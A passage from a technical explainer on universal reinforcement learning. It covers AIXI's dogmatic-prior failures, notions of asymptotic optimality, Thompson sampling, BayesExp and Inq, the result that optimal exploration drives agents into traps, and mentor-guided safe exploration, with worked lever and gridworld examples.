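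This argument is plausible but not a proof, because it relies on a notion of an ordinary machine that nobody has managed to define. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* therefore concludes only that if some class of machines is well suited to induction, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights on universal mixtures. The dogmatic prior shows that an agent can act badly even when its prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, but not that a typical universal prior makes an agent act badly. Orseau's result applies to every universal prior, but it guarantees only that the agent fails in at least one environment.

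### When the agent leaves

The agent can abandon π if π does badly enough. For example, if ε = 0.1 and the best alternative to π is worth 0.5 under ξ, departing is worth 0.091 × 0.5, or about 0.045. The agent therefore departs when the value of π falls below that. Once it has departed, the first response from the environment that ν rules out, such as a positive reward, permanently reduces the weight of ν to 0, so ν no longer affects the agent's choices.

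The agent may also stop following π before it has learned what π earns. The theorem requires π's value under ξ to exceed ε, but at the start that value may be far below π's true value. A small enough ε can prevent this. Suppose the true environment is deterministic, starts with weight 2^(−100), and never lets π's value fall below 0.5. The posterior weight of a deterministic environment can't fall while its predictions come true, so π's value under ξ is always at least 2^(−101). Any ε below that keeps the agent following π throughout, but requires a translator of about 100 bits instead of 4.

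For most purposes a less extreme ε is enough. With ε = 2^(−20), about one in a million, the agent values departing from π at less than a millionth, so it won't keep following a policy that earns practically nothing, but it can keep following a mediocre one. If π earns a single reward of 1 every hundred steps and γ = 0.9, its value never falls below about three in a million. An agent that has learned this pattern keeps following π, even if another policy would earn 1 at every step.

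### A supervised learning phase

Another possible remedy is to train the agent before letting it act on its own. During training, an operator overrides its choices and makes it try actions it would otherwise avoid. The agent learns as much from a forced action as from a free one, because the probabilities of its actions cancel out of the posterior weights. With the dogmatic prior above, a single forced pull of lever B that yields a reward of 1 reduces the weight of ν from 0.909 to 0, so the operator doesn't need to force that lever again.

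However, we can adapt the prior to any training period. Let ν copy ξ for the first N steps whatever the agent does, and punish departures from π only after that. Training for N steps then leaves the ratio of the weights at 10 to 1, and the agent follows π as soon as training ends. The program for this environment is longer only by the few bits needed to describe N, so the translators can still be short. Longer training would provide evidence against this ν, but no fixed length works for every universal prior.

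Suppose there is also a third lever that the operator never pulls because it might destroy the laboratory. Even with longer training, the agent's beliefs about that lever can still come largely from its prior. If the prior leads the agent to expect a huge reward from the lever, the agent will pull it once it is free. To test every action during training, the operator would have to pull the lever and risk destroying the laboratory.

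Training therefore helps when the prior is not too wrong and its errors concern things the operator can safely demonstrate. Training could be useful in practice even if an agent with such a reasonable prior would explore sensibly by itself, because a real agent can only approximate its prior, and guided experience could correct errors in the approximation. The designer still has to choose a reasonable prior.

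### AIXI's optimality in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in how fully they report these results. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes the classical agent as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising". Every policy is Pareto-optimal. A policy is self-optimising if its value approaches the optimum in every environment of a class, and Hutter's theorem guarantees this for Bayesian agents only if some policy can achieve it. No policy can achieve it in the class of all computable environments. For example, the same first action may lead to permanent reward in one environment and permanent punishment in another, and the agent can't tell beforehand which environment it is in.

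Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence and use the Legg-Hutter score to give their idea of superintelligence some formal grounding. They specify that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's universal prior, though AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment.

AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior, even when that prior is dogmatic and makes it pull lever A forever. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI solves the problem of exploration implicitly and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior is sufficiently certain from the start, before it has tested its belief.

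They also note that people often consider the choice of universal machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. For an agent it can matter in the limit too, as the 4-bit translator shows. They cite neither Leike and Hutter's paper nor Orseau's refutation, although Orseau and Hutter are both among the authors. They do say they don't use the Legg-Hutter score literally, and their discussion of how AI might develop doesn't depend on a particular universal machine.

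Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, call AIXI a theoretical gold standard because its class of environments is so broad, but they explain that it doesn't always converge to optimal behaviour. They cite Orseau's results, describe the dogmatic prior, and point out that choosing a suitable universal machine makes Solomonoff's own prior dogmatic. They add that giving AIXI a good exploration component can reduce the problem.

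## Exploration as a remedy, and its price

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may never pull lever B and so never learn what reward it gives. An agent that keeps trying such actions from time to time, whatever its prior predicts, learns their rewards. In every computable environment, several agents of this kind provably come close to the best value still attainable. But if one of the untried actions is fatal, these agents eventually take it.

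### Three notions of asymptotic optimality

At any point in a history, we can compare the value of the agent's policy in the true environment with the best value that any policy could still attain from there. Call the difference the gap. An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap goes to 0 in each of them. Histories can be random, so this has several versions:

- Strong asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the gap goes to 0.
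- Weak asymptotic optimality: with probability 1, the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to 0.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap at step t goes to 0 as t grows.

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, lever B always gives 0, and γ = 0.9. Each pull of B lowers the value by 0.05. An agent that pulls A except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it pulls B, has a gap of at least 0.05 whenever it pulls B, so it is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. It meets the weak condition in this environment because it pulls B so rarely, only 20 times in a million steps.

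### Lattimore and Hutter's results

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. The lever example shows why. When B pays nothing, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pulling it, because each pull opens a gap of 0.05. Suppose the last pull is at step T. In a second environment, B pays 0 up to step T and 1 afterwards. The agent sees the same rewards in both environments, so in the second one it also pulls A forever after step T, with a gap of 0.5. The second environment is computable because its program only has to store T.

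This argument need not apply to an agent that chooses at random. Suppose the agent pulls B with probability 1/t at step t. Its value is an average over its random choices, so when B gives no reward, the gap at step t is at most 0.5/t, which goes to 0. But the probabilities 1/t add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent pulls B infinitely often.

No computable deterministic agent can achieve even weak optimality, because an environment can compute the agent's next action and give reward 0 for that action and 1 for any other. Lattimore and Hutter reply that such an environment is about as complex as the agent, and that the world is not usually adversarial in this way, though another learning agent might be.

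With a sufficiently far-sighted discount function, incomputable agents fail too. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at step t half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t, so an opportunity that takes t steps to unlock is worth having. But repeatedly checking for such opportunities takes so long that the agent's average value suffers.

For a constant discount factor such as 0.9, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It acts as if the first environment in a fixed list that fits the history were the true one. At step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about log t random actions. With natural logarithms, the first million steps contain about 14 bursts and about a hundred random actions. If the agent's model kept making it miss a better policy, the random actions in some burst would eventually match that policy for long enough to contradict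 the model.

This can take an extremely long time. If the better policy requires 44 particular choices between two levers, a long enough burst has a 2^(−44) chance of starting with them. The agent needs about 18 trillion such bursts on average, but by step t it has made only about ln t of them.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores in a more directed way. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between options like the two levers. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, apply it to any countable class of environments. The agent repeats three steps:

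1. It draws an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which lasts until the remaining rewards carry less than a small share ε of the discount weight. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this takes 44 steps.
3. It updates the weights on what it has seen and draws again, using a smaller ε as time goes on.

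This overcomes the dogmatic prior of Section 7, where an environment ν that punishes any pull of B had a posterior weight of 0.909, and pulling A never changed that weight. Suppose the remaining 0.091 is split as in Section 6, with 5 per cent on B giving reward 1 and 95 per cent on B giving reward 0. A Thompson sampler draws the reward-1 hypothesis with probability 0.091 × 0.05, or about once in 220 draws. Each draw lasts 44 steps, so the sampler first pulls B after roughly 9,700 steps on average. If B does give reward 1, the first reward rules out both ν and the reward-0 hypothesis.

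The same mechanism works against other bad priors. With probability 1, the true environment's posterior weight stays above some positive number, so the agent draws that environment again and again. Exploration has to continue forever because the threats in a prior can start after any fixed training period, as Section 7 showed, but delaying them doesn't work against an agent that never stops drawing environments.

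Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of the class, without assuming that the environment is stationary or free of traps. The proof uses the on-policy convergence of Section 6, which makes the agent's forecasts about its own policy become accurate. That policy has a positive probability of following the best policy for each environment that keeps its weight, so the forecasts about those best policies must become accurate too.

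Let ρ be an environment that the agent draws late in its life. With high probability, ρ and the true environment μ nearly agree on the value of two policies, the one that is best in μ and the one that is best in ρ. If they agree to within 0.01, then

(μ's best policy in μ) ≤ (μ's best policy in ρ) + 0.01 ≤ (ρ's best policy in ρ) + 0.01 ≤ (ρ's best policy in μ) + 0.02,

where each bracket stands for a value. The policy that the agent follows is therefore at most 0.02 worse than the best one.

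Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to a plan. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a path to a high reward, with two unrewarded steps along the way, may open at some unknown time. If the path never opens, the agent still tries it infinitely often. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it continues with the plan. With γ = 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimal value.

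The 2016 theorem shows only that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, and leaves open whether it is weakly optimal. Some later papers, including *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), nevertheless describe it as weakly optimal.

Exploration can also sacrifice a lot of reward. In another example from Leike and colleagues, one lever is known to give a reward slightly below 1, and exactly one of n others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. If the known lever gives 0.99 and n is 1,000, AIXI stays with the known lever, while a Thompson sampler tries about 500 worthless levers on average before finding the best one. Even if it draws again after every pull, it loses about 495 in reward, and at a gain of 0.01 per pull it needs about 49,500 further pulls to make up the loss.

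### Regret and recoverability

Leike and colleagues measure such losses by regret, the expected total undiscounted reward that the agent loses over m steps compared with the best policy for those steps. In general, regret can grow in proportion to m, because the agent may enter a trap, a part of the environment with low reward and no way out.

The regret theorem therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onwards goes to 0 as t grows. Regret per step then goes to 0 for any agent that is optimal in mean, if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. The theorem covers Thompson sampling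 but gives no rate.

With a constant discount factor, recoverability is a strong assumption. Suppose returning from a wrong turn always takes ten unrewarded steps. With γ = 0.9, those steps carry 65 per cent of the discount weight, however long the agent has been running, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, under which the horizon grows roughly like √t. At step 1,000,000, the next ten steps carry only about 0.5 per cent of the weight, so the detour hardly matters.

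### Exploring for information

A Thompson sampler only tries policies that are best in some environment it considers possible. Suppose a third lever pays either 0.1 or 0.3, and the agent is certain of this. While lever A pays 0.5, the agent never pulls the third lever, so it never learns which amount it pays. This doesn't affect the agent's reward.

Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) acts like AIXI most of the time but also calculates its expected information gain, the average amount by which future responses would shift its posterior weights, measured by relative entropy. If the most informative policy has an expected gain above a threshold over the next effective horizon, BayesExp follows that policy for the whole horizon. The threshold falls towards 0 over time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* lists BayesExp as weakly optimal, and Leike and colleagues add the condition that the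 horizon must grow more slowly than t.

Other agents seek information instead of reward. Orseau's entropy-seeking agent prefers observations to which it assigns low probability, so noise easily draws it away from informative observations. A fair coin, for example, gives it one bit of surprise on every toss. The information-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter stops seeking tosses once it knows the coin is fair, because further tosses don't change its posterior weights. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes both agents as strongly optimal in deterministic computable environments. This must refer to the information they collect, since Lattimore and Hutter's theorem rules out strong optimality for reward.

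Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed an agent, Inq, that is strongly optimal for reward. Leike and colleagues had left open whether such an agent could exist. At each step, Inq considers the most informative expedition of every length m, including those it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability proportional to that expedition's expected information gain, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

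Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a ten-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition ten times in a row, which has a probability below 10^(−30). If it did commit to long expeditions, a large gap would open each time one began, as happens with Thompson sampling.

Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and the total probability of exploring goes to 0. But as long as Inq still expects to gain information from an expedition, it has some chance of completing it. In the limit, therefore, Inq has nothing left to learn from any course of action over any fixed number of steps, and its forecasts converge for all of them. AIXI lacks this guarantee about untried actions. The guarantee holds in every computable environment, including random ones, if the effective horizon stays bounded. However, no program can compute Inq, or any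 other agent that is strongly optimal in this class.

A simpler schedule would not be enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent exploring with probability 1/t at step t can miss rare opportunities. Suppose lever B gives a reward of 1 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. From step 1,024 onwards, the chance that the agent ever explores at one of these steps is below 1 in 500.

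Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, get close to strong optimality with exploration at a constant rate. Their agent, AIQI, uses a Bayesian mixture to predict the total reward that will follow each action, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random with a small fixed probability τ. Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above 0, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability 1, the gap eventually stays at or below ε. The theorem assumes that the mixture includes the true distribution of rewards under AIQI's own policy. That policy depends on the mixture, so this is the grain-of-truth problem again, which Kim and Lee solve with the reflective oracles of Section 4.

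### Gridworld experiments

Aslanides and colleagues ran the first experiments with most of these agents and released their software, AIXIjs, with the paper. The environment is a square grid of tiles, some of which are walls. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay where it is, and it sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. On a dispenser tile it receives 100 with some fixed probability, but a dispenser looks like an empty tile. The best policy is to find the dispenser with the highest probability and stay there.

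Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Each grid had one dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. The three agents did about equally well on grids of 10 × 10 tiles, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on grids of 20 × 20.

These runs test approximations of the agents, on grids that contain no traps. The agents planned only six steps ahead, although with a discount factor of 0.99 those steps carry only 6 per cent of the total weight. Cohen and colleagues think this short horizon explains Thompson sampling's poor result on the larger grid. It often drew a grid whose dispenser was more than six steps away, so it could not plan a route and moved at random.

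### Trying everything

The gap compares an agent with the best policy starting from its current history. If the agent is in a trap where every policy earns 0, the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. An agent that destroys itself at the first step is therefore strongly optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* treats this problem as probably unavoidable when an agent learns in an environment with traps.

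Cohen and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that asymptotic optimality drives agents into traps. Their theorem assumes that no policy's value approaches the maximum of 1 in the true environment. Suppose a strongly optimal agent keeps getting the opportunity to try something, such as pulling lever B three times in a row.

If the agent tries this only n times, its history is the same in another computable environment, which behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has tried this n + 1 times and then gives the maximum reward forever. In that second environment, each new opportunity gives access to a value close to 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. The gap doesn't go to 0, so the agent isn't strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try everything infinitely often.

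Suppose that one of these things destroys the agent with probability 0.01 each time the agent tries it. The agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. With probability 1, the agent either is eventually destroyed or reaches a point after which no recurring, recognisable opportunity gives it any fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer reach any danger has usually lost most of its other abilities too, although they grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program.

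The theorem holds whatever event "destroyed" stands for, even a good one. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result about dangers that remain accessible for a positive fraction of the time. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the true environment offers a value close to 1.

Low exploration rates don't prevent this. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 0.5, lever B ends all reward forever, and an agent pulls a random lever with probability 0.001 at each step. With γ = 0.9, its gap is never more than about 0.0025, yet it pulls B after only 2,000 steps on average.

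The Thompson sampler that overcame the dogmatic prior also faces this danger. It pulled lever B although it gave a weight of 0.909 to an environment where doing so ends all reward. If that environment had been the true one, the agent would have lost all later reward. Before the first pull, the agent cannot tell from its history whether the threat is real or comes only from a bad prior. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high.

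The argument requires the agent to treat every computable environment as possible. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier situation. The resulting guarantees don't carry over to environments where some mistakes are permanent.

### Learning from a mentor

Another approach is to leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

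With a bounded horizon, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor provably goes to 0, and Mentee's value is eventually at least about as high as the mentor's. As less remains to be learned, Mentee's forecasts of what the mentor's policy and its own would earn become accurate. If its own policy kept earning less, the forecasts would show this and Mentee would change its policy. Mentee can also do better than the mentor, because it doesn't have to imitate.

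The theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a countable class on which Mentee has a prior. The mentor needn't be close to optimal, but the designer has to trust the mentor not to do anything disastrous, since Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices. Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the current history, and a mentor who takes over in a trap can't do better.

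Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on 10 × 10 grids where each tile had a 0.2 probability of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

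Cohen and colleagues describe a result by Vanessa Kosoy that gives a stronger guarantee, but only for environments with finitely many states where the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite, even over an infinite life. This method doesn't work in general environments, because no history ever repeats and the agent would never find an exact precedent.

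*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) replaces exact precedents with similar ones. Its agent asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is unlike anything it has experienced. Under standard assumptions from learning theory, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and asks less and less often, even when some errors are irreparable. The main additional assumption, called local generalization, is that what the mentor does in one situation is also nearly right in similar ones. A trap that closely resembles a safe situation would violate this assumption, and the agent could still fall into it.
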